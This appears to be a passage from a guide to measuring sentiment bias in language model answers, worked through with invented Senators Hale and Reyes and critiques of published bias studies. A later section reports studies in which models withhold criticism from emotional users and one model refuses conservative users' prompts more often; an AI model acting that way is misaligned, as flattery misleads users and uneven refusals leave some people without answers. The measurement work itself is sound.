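After scoring a model's answers about Senators Hale and Reyes, a tester can compare how often the model praises each senator, how positive its average answer about each one is, or how widely each senator's scores are spread. These comparisons can give different gaps. They will nearly always show some gap, even if the model treats the two senators alike, because its answers vary from one run to the next.

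### Rates, means and whole distributions

A difference in rates is the easiest comparison to explain. The model praised Hale in 30% of its answers and Reyes in 20%, a difference of 10 percentage points. But like net sentiment, this difference depends on the label threshold, and at 0.5 Hale's rate is 20 points lower than Reyes's.

A difference in means needs no threshold. Hale's mean of 0.04 is 0.08 below Reyes's 0.12. But if a model writes only neutral answers about one politician, and equal amounts of flattery and insult about another, both means are zero and so is the difference between them.

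Huang and colleagues wanted a measure that would detect such differences without depending on one threshold. They took the size of the difference in rates and averaged it over all thresholds:

W<sub>1</sub>(a, b) = average over τ of |P(S<sub>a</sub> > τ) − P(S<sub>b</sub> > τ)|.

Their scores S run from 0 to 1, and the threshold τ takes every value in that range with equal weight. The result equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Törnberg and Schimmel applied the same measure to multiple-choice answers. The 13-point difference between baker and accountant is a distance of 0.13.

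### The test with countries, occupations and names

Huang and colleagues wrote ten prompt templates each for countries, occupations and first names. They filled the templates with 10 countries, 29 occupations or 34 first names, making prompts such as "People from Libya are", and sampled 1,000 continuations of every prompt. The country prompts alone produced 100,000 texts per model. Google's sentiment service, a BERT classifier trained on film reviews and the opinion-word count each scored the texts.

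They summarized the distances in two ways. For M openings and K countries, their individual fairness score is the average distance over all pairs of countries and all openings:

I.F. = [2 / (M K(K − 1))] Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>a,b</sub> W<sub>1</sub>(P<sub>a,m</sub>, P<sub>b,m</sub>).

P<sub>a,m</sub> is the distribution of scores for country a after opening m, and the inner sum counts each pair once. With ten countries and ten openings, the score averages 450 distances. The group fairness score pools the openings and compares each group with all the texts together:

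G.F. = (1/K) Σ<sub>a</sub> W<sub>1</sub>(P<sub>a</sub>, P<sub>all</sub>).

Despite the names, a lower score means a fairer model in both cases.

Pooling can hide differences that cancel out. Suppose a model writes more warmly about musicians from Chile than about musicians from Denmark, but more coldly about news from Chile, by the same amount. The pooled distributions could match, giving a group score near zero, while the individual score would include both differences. The group score is also lower because it compares each group with a total that includes that group. With two groups of equal size, such as the 17 female and 17 male names, the score is exactly half the distance between them.

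The choice of countries makes the country scores hard to generalize. Huang and colleagues first ran a long list of countries through one of their models and kept those with the most positive or most negative texts, including Syria, Iraq, Denmark and Iceland. Choosing extremes is a sensible way to test whether a gap exists, but it overstates the typical gap between two countries.

To check the scorers, two people rated each of 100 generated sentences. The rank correlation with these human ratings was 0.75 for Google's service, 0.79 for the BERT classifier and 0.67 for the word count, where 1 means that both sets of scores put the sentences in the same order. The raters agreed only moderately with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so no scorer could have matched every rating.

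### Closing the gap at the cost of relevance

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps in two models they had trained, one on news and one on Wikipedia. Their first method penalized the model during training if its internal representation of a text changed when they swapped, say, one occupation for another. The second penalized only the part of the change that a sentiment classifier could detect. Both methods shrank the gaps, and stronger penalties usually shrank them further.

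The texts also became less relevant to the prompt. For the news model and the occupation prompts, 17.9% of the original continuations counted as relevant on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. At the strongest penalties, this fell to 5.9% with the first method and 8.4% with the second. The share that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9% to about 2%. The model still predicted ordinary news text almost as well as before, so a standard quality check would not have detected the damage. In an extreme case, a model wrote nearly the same sentence about a new job as a sheriff and a new job as a designer.

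A gap of zero in tone between groups can mean that the model's answers don't depend on who the question is about. A chatbot that gave the same platitudes about every senator would pass any test of equal tone, so testers should report a measure of relevance alongside the gap.

The trade-off may be less severe with newer methods. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding a model jointly on matched pairs of prompts. It reports that this reduced differences between demographic groups without lowering overall quality, and that the model still adapted its answer when the group was relevant to the question. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, was found to raise average quality but widen the quality gap between groups.

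### The distance between Hale and Reyes

For the two senators, the share of answers above the threshold changes only at the five scores that occur in the data:

| Threshold | Hale's answers above it | Reyes's answers above it | Difference × width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 to −0.4 | 90% | 100% | −0.10 × 0.4 = −0.04 |
| −0.4 to 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 30% | 20% | +0.10 × 0.4 = +0.04 |
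| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0% | 20% | −0.20 × 0.4 = −0.08 |

The absolute values in the last column add up to 0.16, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance, and the signed values add up to −0.08, which is the difference in means. The distance is twice as large because the distributions cross, with Hale ahead at thresholds between 0 and 0.4 and behind at others. If one senator were ahead or level at every threshold, the two figures would be the same size. The distance would be 0.08 on Huang and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, so any report of the distance has to state the scale.

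The distance doesn't show which senator has the higher scores, because it would still be 0.16 if their scores were swapped. It can support the claim that the model treats them differently, but a tester who wants to claim that the model favours Reyes also needs the signed difference in means.

The distance is also above zero in almost any real sample, even without bias, because random differences between two samples all add to the total and can't cancel out. If the tester randomly split the 200 scores into two groups of 100, the groups would be about 0.056 apart on average. With only ten answers per senator, two samples from the same distribution would be about 0.17 apart, slightly more than the distance measured between Hale and Reyes.

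Shuffling therefore provides the right baseline. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models can produce random numbers, reported how many standard deviations each distance lay above the average of the shuffled data. For Hale and Reyes, the distance is about four standard deviations above that average, if all the answers are independent. Fewer than one shuffle in a hundred would produce a distance of 0.16 or more. Some smaller distances could be due to chance. When people rated 50 sentences about a designer and 50 about an accountant, Huang and colleagues' training method had reduced the distance from 0.333 to 0.056, which is about what chance alone could produce with samples of that size.

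### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Another common measure compares each distribution with the average of the two. With M = (P + Q)/2,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p<sub>i</sub> log(p<sub>i</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ q<sub>i</sub> log(q<sub>i</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>).

Here p<sub>i</sub>, q<sub>i</sub> and m<sub>i</sub> are the shares of answers in category i. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and highest when they have no category in common. The maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms, as in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), and about 0.69 with natural logarithms, as in *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge medical urgency. Some studies report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance. In *BIPOLAR*, Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025) applied the divergence to sentiment scores for Russia and Ukraine.

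Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the divergence ignores the order of the categories. Suppose every answer about one politician scores 0. The divergence is 1 whether every answer about another politician scores +0.1 or +1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The result also depends heavily on how the tester groups the scores. If each exact score for Hale and Reyes gets its own category, the divergence is 0.35 in base 2. With only three categories (positive, neutral and negative), it is 0.01, because mild and lavish praise both count as positive.

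The Wasserstein distance is usually the better choice for graded sentiment scores. The divergence suits categories with no natural order, such as the main emotion in an answer. The Wasserstein distance assumes that the spacing of the scale is meaningful, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that numbered answer options often lack meaningful spacing. That study calculated both measures and weighted them equally in a composite.

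### Counting the groups above a threshold

*ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a Meta study of five families of early language models, counted the groups that a model might be writing about too negatively. A classifier labelled each text as toxic or not, or as showing negative regard or not. The study counted a group if the upper end of the 95% interval for its rate of negative texts was above the background rate, which was the share of negative texts across all prompts. The bias score is the percentage of groups counted. Across all prompt sets combined, it ranged from 58% for the smallest BlenderBot 3 model to 83% for the largest OPT model.

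This rule counts every group whose interval has an upper end above the background rate, so a high score does not mean that most groups get worse treatment than average. Having fewer texts per group tends to raise the score. The rule can also give a perfectly fair model a much higher score than a model most people would call far more biased. If ten groups all have a true rate of 4%, the upper end of nearly every interval will be above 4%, and the score will be close to 100%. If nine groups have a rate of 1% and the tenth has 31%, the background is again 4%, but with 1,000 texts per group only the tenth group counts, and the score is 10%.

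Esiobu and colleagues recommend also tracking the rate for the worst-treated group, which would be 4% for the first model and 31% for the second. Another solution is to count only groups whose lower limit is above the background, since the data show worse treatment only for those groups.

### Could the gap be due to chance?

If the tester ran the whole test again, the gap would change. The standard error is the typical size of that change. For n independent answers with variance s², the standard error of the mean is √(s²/n), and for a gap between two means it is

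√(s<sub>a</sub>²/n<sub>a</sub> + s<sub>b</sub>²/n<sub>b</sub>).

The variance is 0.112 for Hale's scores and 0.131 for Reyes's, so the standard error of their gap is √(0.00112 + 0.00131) = 0.049. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

| Measure | Hale minus Reyes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive answers | +0.10 | 0.061 | −0.02 to +0.22 |
| Share of negative answers | 0 | 0.042 | −0.08 to +0.08 |
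| Net sentiment | +0.10 | 0.081 | −0.06 to +0.26 |
| Mean score | −0.08 | 0.049 | −0.18 to +0.02 |

All four intervals include zero. Net sentiment favoured Hale and the mean favoured Reyes, but neither lead can be distinguished from chance, so there may be no contradiction to explain. The shuffled scores show that the model treats the two senators differently, since all of its praise for Hale is mild and all of its praise for Reyes is strong, but not that it favours either senator overall.

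An interval that includes zero is also weak evidence of fairness. The interval for the mean score includes a gap of 0.18 in Reyes's favour. The tester would need about 300 independent answers per senator to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.08.

These formulas assume that the averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that error bars calculated this way are usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

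### Many answers to the same prompt

The figure of 0.049 assumes 100 different prompts. Suppose instead that the tester wrote ten prompts and sampled ten answers to each. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, because a question about a famine gets grim answers every time and a question about a festival gets cheerful ones. If m answers share each prompt and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean grows by a factor known as the design effect:

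1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor, rising from 0.049 to about 0.115, and the interval for the gap becomes −0.31 to +0.15. The 100 answers about each senator contain only as much information as 18 independent ones.

Even unlimited answers to the same ten prompts would reduce the standard error only to 0.110, because the random error from the choice of prompts would remain. A tester who can collect 100 answers per senator should write 100 prompts and collect one answer to each.

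*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this arithmetic on mathematics questions made from templates. With 100 questions from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the model's true score only 51% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Neither paper studied tone, where the correlation may be higher or lower, but a tester can estimate it from a small pilot.

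### Pairing and resampling by prompt

Matched prompts allow the tester to recover some precision. Instead of comparing two overall averages, the tester subtracts Reyes's score from Hale's within each prompt, then calculates the mean and standard error of those differences. If a famine makes both answers equally grim, it no longer affects the result. Miller gives the general formula, in which r is the correlation between the two sets of scores:

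SE<sub>paired</sub> = √(SE<sub>a</sub>² + SE<sub>b</sub>² − 2r SE<sub>a</sub>SE<sub>b</sub>).

With 100 matched prompts and r = 0.5, the standard error of the gap between Hale and Reyes falls from 0.049 to 0.035. The interval is then −0.15 to −0.01, which excludes zero. The same 200 scores can give a significant result or not, depending on which answers share a prompt, so a published file of scores should include the prompt for each one. If there are several answers per senator for each prompt, the first step is to average their scores within that prompt.

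Pairing doesn't always change the conclusion. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 exam questions and found that 5 of 15 differences were significant with or without pairing.

For measures with no simple formula, the tester can use the bootstrap. A computer randomly draws as many prompts as the original set contains, with replacement, and includes all of each drawn prompt's answers about both senators. It recalculates the gap, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual answers instead would treat ten answers to one prompt as independent. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, can resample whole groups this way, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the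 same with all the paraphrases of a question.

The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of prompts. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. Widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, with a correlation estimated from other questions, worked better, and these intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

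Checking whether the interval includes zero also fails for measures that can't be negative. Every resampled Wasserstein distance is above zero, so the interval will almost never include zero, even when there is no real difference. Shuffling is safer here, but it must also keep answers with their prompts, so the computer swaps the two senators' answers within randomly chosen prompts and recalculates the distance each time. The tester can also question the model twice about the same senator and measure the distance between the two sets of answers, as the study of disposition drift does with two samples from one model.

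None of these methods accounts for the choice of scorer. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) counted the choice of model judge and the wording of its instructions as sources of error. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the real ones were two to three times as large. Differences among three judges made up 44% of the variance in the safety test, and collecting more answers would not have reduced it. Subtracting one senator's score from the other's removes a judge's general harshness, but not its harshness towards one of them. Using three judges and three wordings cut the error in the safety test by about half.

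### Comparing many politicians

Comparing each of 20 senators with every other takes 190 tests. At the usual 5% level, nine or ten of the differences would be statistically significant on average even if the model treated all the senators alike.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 190 pairs, a gap counts as a finding only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.026% of the time. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It sorts the comparisons from the least likely under chance to the most likely, tests the first at 5%/190, the second at 5%/189 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Both methods limit the risk of reporting any false findings. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a first search for politicians to study more closely.

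Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference in 19% of the uncorrected tests, compared with 4% after the Bonferroni correction. On the real exam questions, only three of the five significant differences remained significant after the correction.

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is especially misleading. If 50 senators have the same true mean and the model gives 100 independent answers about each, with scores as variable as Hale's and Reyes's, the highest and lowest averages will typically be about 0.16 apart. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this and several other common summaries of group differences are too high on average, particularly when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, they give a simple correction:

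true variance ≈ variance of the observed means − average squared standard error.

In the example with 50 senators, the two terms on the right are about equal, so the estimate is close to zero, as it should be.

In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) adapted Huang and colleagues' test to five newer models. They scored each model by the largest Wasserstein distance between any two of 31 nationalities, with about ten prompts per nationality. Distances from so few prompts are noisy, and the largest of the 465 pairwise distances will be far above the typical one. The resulting rankings of the models differed greatly from those of a question-answering test and a model judge. They attribute this to differences between the methods, but noise may be part of the explanation, and they report no error bars that would help readers judge how much.

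The correction has to include every comparison the tester made, even those left out of the published results. Someone who tries two scorers, three thresholds and ten topics has compared Hale and Reyes 60 times. Choosing one main comparison before collecting any answers avoids most of the correction. The tester can then use the other 59 to check whether the result depends on the method.

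## How the user's tone changes the tone of the answer

The comparisons of Hale and Reyes so far have used one calm version of each question, but people also ask charged questions, worded with strong emotion or partisan language. A supporter might ask "What makes Senator Hale so effective?" and an opponent might ask "Why has Senator Hale been such a disaster?" OpenAI's political test includes some charged prompts like these. If charged wording changes the answers about one senator more than those about the other, a test with only calm questions will miss the difference.

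### The transition matrix

To measure this, the tester writes each question in a negative, a neutral and a positive version, and labels every answer as negative, neutral or positive. The results go into a table called a transition matrix, with a row for each tone of prompt and a column for each tone of answer. If n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of answers with tone j to prompts with tone i, the entry is

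M<sub>ij</sub> = n<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> n<sub>ik</sub>,

so each row adds up to 1. Suppose the tester asks 20 questions about each senator in all three tones, with these invented results:

| Tone of the prompt | Hale: negative / neutral / positive answers | Reyes: negative / neutral / positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.10 / 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.70 / 0.20 |
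| Positive | 0.00 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.40 / 0.60 |

The user's tone changes the sentiment of the model's answers more when the subject is Reyes than when it is Hale. Hostile questions lower net sentiment to −0.20 for Hale and −0.40 for Reyes, while admiring questions raise it to +0.50 for Hale and +0.60 for Reyes. The neutral rows are identical, so neutral questions alone would show no gap.

The Frobenius distance reduces the difference between two matrices to one number. It squares the difference in each cell, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

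d(A, B) = √(Σ<sub>ij</sub> (a<sub>ij</sub> − b<sub>ij</sub>)²).

Four cells differ here, two by 0.20 and two by 0.10, so the distance is √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.32. The maximum distance for three rows is √6, or about 2.45.

This distance ignores the order of the categories, as the Jensen-Shannon divergence does. It also has no sign and is above zero in almost any real sample, like the Wasserstein distance. With 20 independent questions per tone, two samples from the same matrix would typically be nearly 0.4 apart, so the 0.32 between Hale and Reyes could easily be chance. With 100 questions per tone, two such samples would typically be about 0.17 apart.

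Readers can check a published matrix by averaging its first column, which must equal the overall share of negative answers if each tone has the same number of prompts. For Hale, the average is (0.30 + 0.10 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.13.

### A small test of GPT-4

A 2025 experiment applied this method to GPT-4, using 52 questions on everyday and controversial subjects. Each question had three versions, for a total of 156 prompts. GPT-4 answered each prompt once and then rated its own answers.

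The experiment led to three claims. The first was that GPT-4 shows an "emotional rebound", compensating for a user's negativity with upbeat answers. It was supposedly three times less likely to answer negatively when the question was negative than when it was neutral. The second was that its answers have a "tone floor", a limit on how negative they get. The third was that the user's tone has no effect on answers about sensitive topics such as politics and justice.

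The published tables don't support the threefold difference. Negative and neutral prompts each got negative answers 11.5% of the time (six out of 52). The rows of the matrix also don't average to the stated overall shares, so at least one of the tables contains an error.

On sensitive topics, 67% of the negatively worded prompts got negative answers, which is hard to reconcile with a tone floor. All 52 negative prompts together produced only six negative answers, so if both tables describe the same answers, the sensitive group had at most nine questions. The user's tone might still make no difference on those topics, if calm questions got negative answers just as often. But with nine questions per tone, even a difference of 40 percentage points could be due to chance.

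A more basic problem is that the instruction asked GPT-4 to rate stance (whether each answer took an affirmative or a negative position) rather than tone. If a user asks "Isn't it hopeless to start the piano at fifty?", the answer "No, it's a wonderful age to begin!" is warm but takes a negative position, while the gloomier "Yes, I'm afraid it is" takes an affirmative one. Ratings like these can't establish that tone rebounds or has a floor.

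Negative wording did not visibly make GPT-4's answers more negative. Even this limited finding is uncertain, because an observed rate of six out of 52 is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 23%.

An apparent rebound can also be a reaction to the claim in the prompt. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared prompts made from fixed templates with prompts written by a language model. Templates containing the phrase "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine being justified" drew substantially pro-Ukraine answers, while the model-written prompts drew mostly neutral ones. Even templates meant to be neutral seemed to act as leading questions. A tester who adds "don't you think so?" to a question may therefore be measuring how the model responds to pressure to agree.

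### Emotional prompts and accuracy

Several experiments with emotional prompts measured the accuracy of the answers rather than their tone. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks, including school mathematics and medicine. Across three models, accuracy usually changed very little, though it varied more on questions about social situations. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made only a modest further difference on the medical questions.

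In *Bidirectional Emotional Influence in Human–LLM Interaction*, Gozzi and Fallucchi tested five smaller models and found gains of up to 4.48 percentage points with joyful or apathetic prompts. The apathetic prompts were their neutral baseline, so the result is mostly evidence that angry and fearful prompts lower performance.

These studies don't show that the tone of the answers is stable, because the answers were mostly numbers, letters or short labels, which have hardly any tone. A model can also give the same correct answer warmly or coldly.

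*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of the user's tone. A language model compared the answers to emotional and neutral prompts, and a positivity score above 0.5 meant that the emotional prompt had made the answer more agreeable. Joyful and encouraging prompts scored higher than angry or insecure ones. The answers seem to follow the user's mood more than counter it, but agreeableness again mixes tone with stance.

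### Loaded words without strong emotion

A prompt can be loaded even if the user sounds calm. In *Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?*, Patel and Pavlick (2021) used 11,735 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia, each with a slanted sentence and an editor's more neutral version. In one pair, the editor had changed "Bush claimed" to "Bush said". Patel and Pavlick had four sizes of GPT-2, and later GPT-3, continue both sentences in each pair.

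The prompts themselves were about equally negative. A sentiment classifier rated 21% of the slanted ones and 20% of the edited ones as negative. GPT-3's continuations differed much more:

| Prompt | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Net sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 46% | 31% | 23% | −0.23 |
| Edited | 30% | 54% | 16% | −0.14 |

Patel and Pavlick print the two neutral shares the other way round, presumably by mistake, because their rows then add up to 123% and 77%.

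The slanted wording raised the share of continuations that weren't neutral from 46% to 69%. Net sentiment changed by only 0.09, because praise and criticism both became more common. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were early models that continued a text, and opinionated sentences on the web are often followed by more opinion. An assistant trained to answer questions may behave differently.

Loaded words still affect current assistants' answers, at least in their stance. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some pairs of prompts differed only in their terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers moved towards the side that uses the term, and the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point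 scale.

Prompts with opposing premises moved the answers 1.14 points apart. For example, one prompt might mention the pressure immigration puts on public services, and the other its contribution to economic growth. These prompts differ in content as well as wording, so part of the gap may come from answers that affirm a true premise.

With multiple-choice answers, a change of terms made GPT-6 Luna switch sides in 20.9% of the pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each switched in fewer than 1%. In free text, the three models averaged only 1.2%. Every topic was contentious, so the results are also evidence that models don't generally stop adapting to the user on sensitive subjects. However, the results concern stance, and an answer could change sides without becoming warmer or colder.

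### Replies to emotional posts

Testers can use social media posts as naturally emotional prompts. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change. The models either replied to each post or continued it as if they were its author. A classifier then sorted the posts and the models' texts into seven categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, surprise and neutral.

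Whether a model continued a comment or replied to it clearly affected the tone of its output. When Google's Gemma continued angry Reddit comments, 34% of its texts were also angry. When it replied, it gave neutral answers to more than half of the comments in each emotional category. The other models also tended to reply neutrally.

Xu and colleagues also concluded that the models' texts were less emotionally intense than the human ones, but this conclusion is much less secure. They used the classifier's probabilities to measure intensity, but these don't show how strong an emotion is. Their table of statistical comparisons with human text also has the same seven rows of results for Reddit and Twitter, assigned to different emotions. For instance, the row for anger on Reddit is identical to the row for disgust on Twitter. At least one half of the table must be wrong. They also describe a general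 shift towards neutrality, but report that anger and fear increased in most cases.

Xu and colleagues compared the models' replies with the original posts, but a person replying to a furious post may also be calmer than its author. To find out whether models are unusually calm, a tester would have to compare the models' replies with human replies to the same posts.

Leaving out neutral replies can change the impression an emotion matrix gives. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) studied a social network whose members were all AI agents. Between 68% and 76% of direct replies were neutral, whatever the emotion of the post. The main analysis excluded these, which made fear the most common response to every emotion, at 32–48% of the remaining replies. Fear made up only about 8–15% of all direct replies.

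A single label per answer can also hide mixed tones. In *AI in Mental Health* (2025), eight models answered questions about depression, anxiety and stress, and their answers averaged 0.653 for optimism and 0.616 for fear on a scale from 0 to 1. In a matrix with one label per answer, such texts would have to be classed as positive or negative, even though a reader might hear both worry and hope.

### Good service and unequal treatment

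A chatbot that used the same tone with everyone would often be unpleasant to talk to. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tests, among other things, whether a model's tone suits the user's mood. In one example, a user's boyfriend has cancelled a long-planned trip to an amusement park. An emotional rebound such as "Stay positive!" loses marks, while a subdued reply that acknowledges the disappointment gains them.

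A change in tone becomes a problem when it also changes the judgement. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, separated the two. They had seven models judge 200 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model judged each post twice, once as a story about someone else and once as a message from the user. When the post came from the user, the models left out between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the criticism they had made when it was about someone else.

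Telling the models about the user's mood made them withhold criticism more often. The rate rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points when the user was lonely, 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful. Li and colleagues interpret the user's emotion as a sign of vulnerability that suppresses criticism. The result for joy suggests that vulnerability is only part of the explanation, since joy produced more than half the increase that loneliness did.

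On a second set of posts, which stated unpopular opinions, the models avoided taking a position more often than they agreed outright. When GPT-4o had disagreed with an opinion, telling it that the user was angry made it 63.2 points more likely to take no position, though this figure is based on only about 38 posts.

A sentiment score could easily miss that a gentle answer has left out a criticism. "That sounds like a painful week, and you were wrong to read her messages" and "That sounds like a painful week, and your feelings make sense" are both gentle, but only the first contains the criticism. Matching a user's style can build trust, as *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes, but it can also create an echo chamber. A lonely user who asks about Hale's asylum law should be able to get a kinder answer and still learn that the courts are failing.

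To test for political bias, the tester also has to compare how much the user's tone changes the answers about each side. Hostile wording lowered net sentiment by 0.30 for Hale and by 0.50 for Reyes. If this difference of 0.20 persisted in a larger sample, it would show unequal treatment of the two senators, even if some adaptation to an angry user is reasonable. The comparison is valid only if the prompts are equally hostile, so the tester should score the prompts as well as the answers, as Patel and Pavlick did. The target of the user's anger also matters. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), people praised, blamed or got angry at ChatGPT itself, and a model may reasonably respond to that differently than to anger at a senator.

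Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave the models short biographies of the person asking. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts, even after repeated attempts, and it failed more often when the user was conservative. Leaving conservatives without an answer more often treats them worse than liberals, even when the refusals are polite.

To check whether a gentler answer also leaves out content, a tester can list the main facts and criticisms that a good answer about Hale's law should contain, then count how many appear in the answers to the angry, sad and calm users. If the counts are equal, the model has changed only its tone. If the sad user gets two of the five criticisms and the calm user gets all five, the model has also left out content.

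## Checking that the score measures tone

A sentiment gap between Senators Hale and Reyes may come from the scorer rather than the model that wrote the answers. A scorer might rate any mention of asylum camps as hostile, or give slightly higher scores to sentences that contain Reyes's name. Collecting more answers only makes such a false gap look more certain. To detect one, the tester has to compare the scores with the judgements of people who have read the same answers.

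### Rating a sample by hand

A scorer that does well on tweets or film reviews may do badly on chatbot answers about asylum law, so the sample used to check it should come from the answers in the test. Suppose each senator has 2,000 answers, 5% of them negative. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten negative answers, too few to show how well the scorer handles criticism. The tester can instead divide each senator's answers into four score bands, from clearly negative to clearly positive, and draw 50 from each. To calculate overall error rates, the tester weights each sampled answer by the number of answers it represents. If the lowest band has 100 answers and a neutral band has 1,500, each sampled answer counts twice in the lowest band and 30 times in the neutral one.

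The raters shouldn't know which senator an answer is about, because people judge the same words differently when they know who said them. In a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, ten people judged whether statements from Austrian election manifestos, randomly labeled with a party, were positive or negative about immigration. A Green Party label made them more likely to call a statement positive, and a label from the far-right Freedom Party made them more likely to call it negative. The tester should therefore replace both senators' names with the same fictional one, remove the party and hide the scorer's result. At least two people, preferably with different politics, should rate each answer separately.

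The tester should publish how often the raters agree. Low agreement can mean that the definition of tone is too vague, in which case the tester has to rewrite it and start again.

Next, the tester should compare the scorer's errors for each senator. Suppose the scorer matches the human label on 85% of the answers about Hale and 85% of those about Reyes. If all its errors about Hale are neutral answers scored as negative, and all its errors about Reyes are neutral answers scored as positive, Hale's net sentiment falls by 0.15 and Reyes's rises by 0.15. This creates a false gap of 0.30, even though the scorer is equally accurate for both. The tester should therefore report how many answers the scorer rated too high and too low for each senator.

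### Sentiment and regard

Sheng and colleagues ran an early check of this kind when they introduced regard, a measure of how well or badly a text makes a group look. They wrote five openings about respect, such as "XYZ was known for", and five about occupations, such as "XYZ worked as". They replaced "XYZ" with women, men, Black people, White people, gay people and straight people in turn, which gave 60 prompts, and generated 100 continuations of each with GPT-2.

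Sheng and colleagues cut every text to one sentence, then randomly picked three texts per prompt that VADER rated positive and three that it rated negative, 360 in total. They replaced each mention of the group with "XYZ", and three people labelled each text for sentiment and for regard. The researchers kept the 302 texts that had a majority label of positive, neutral or negative. On those three labels, the annotators' kappa was 0.60 for sentiment and 0.67 for regard, so regard was no harder to agree on.

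The rank correlations were:

| Comparison | Respect | Occupations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Sentiment and regard are almost the same in descriptions of respect, because writers tend to use adjectives of praise or blame when they say what someone is known for. Sentences about jobs have fewer such words. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The sentence names an occupation without giving an opinion of it, but readers feel contempt because of what they know about the job. Similarly, in politics, "Senator Hale used to lobby for a tobacco company" has no insulting words but would make many readers think less of her.

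A better sentiment scorer would solve only part of this problem. VADER matched human sentiment labels nearly as well for occupations (0.71) as for respect (0.78). Its correlation with human regard labels fell further for occupations, mainly because the human sentiment and regard labels differed more there. A tester who wants to know how a model makes a politician look needs a scorer that measures that directly.

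The 302 texts probably make VADER look better than it is. Sheng and colleagues chose only texts that VADER had rated positive or negative, so the sample can't show how often VADER rates praise or contempt as neutral, which is the error in the pimp example. Leaving out the middle of a scale also tends to raise correlations.

Sheng and colleagues then trained a regard classifier on 212 of the texts. It labelled 79% of 30 test texts correctly, compared with 57% for VADER. With so few test texts, the margin of error on the 79% is about 15 percentage points. On new GPT-2 texts, the classifier generally found larger differences between groups in negative regard than VADER found in negative sentiment. They concluded that tests based on sentiment may underestimate bias.

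### Where scorers go wrong

The table gives invented examples of seven common sources of error.

| Source of error | Example | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Negative subject matter | "Hale's law opened shelters for victims of violence and abuse." | Negative, although the sentence credits her |
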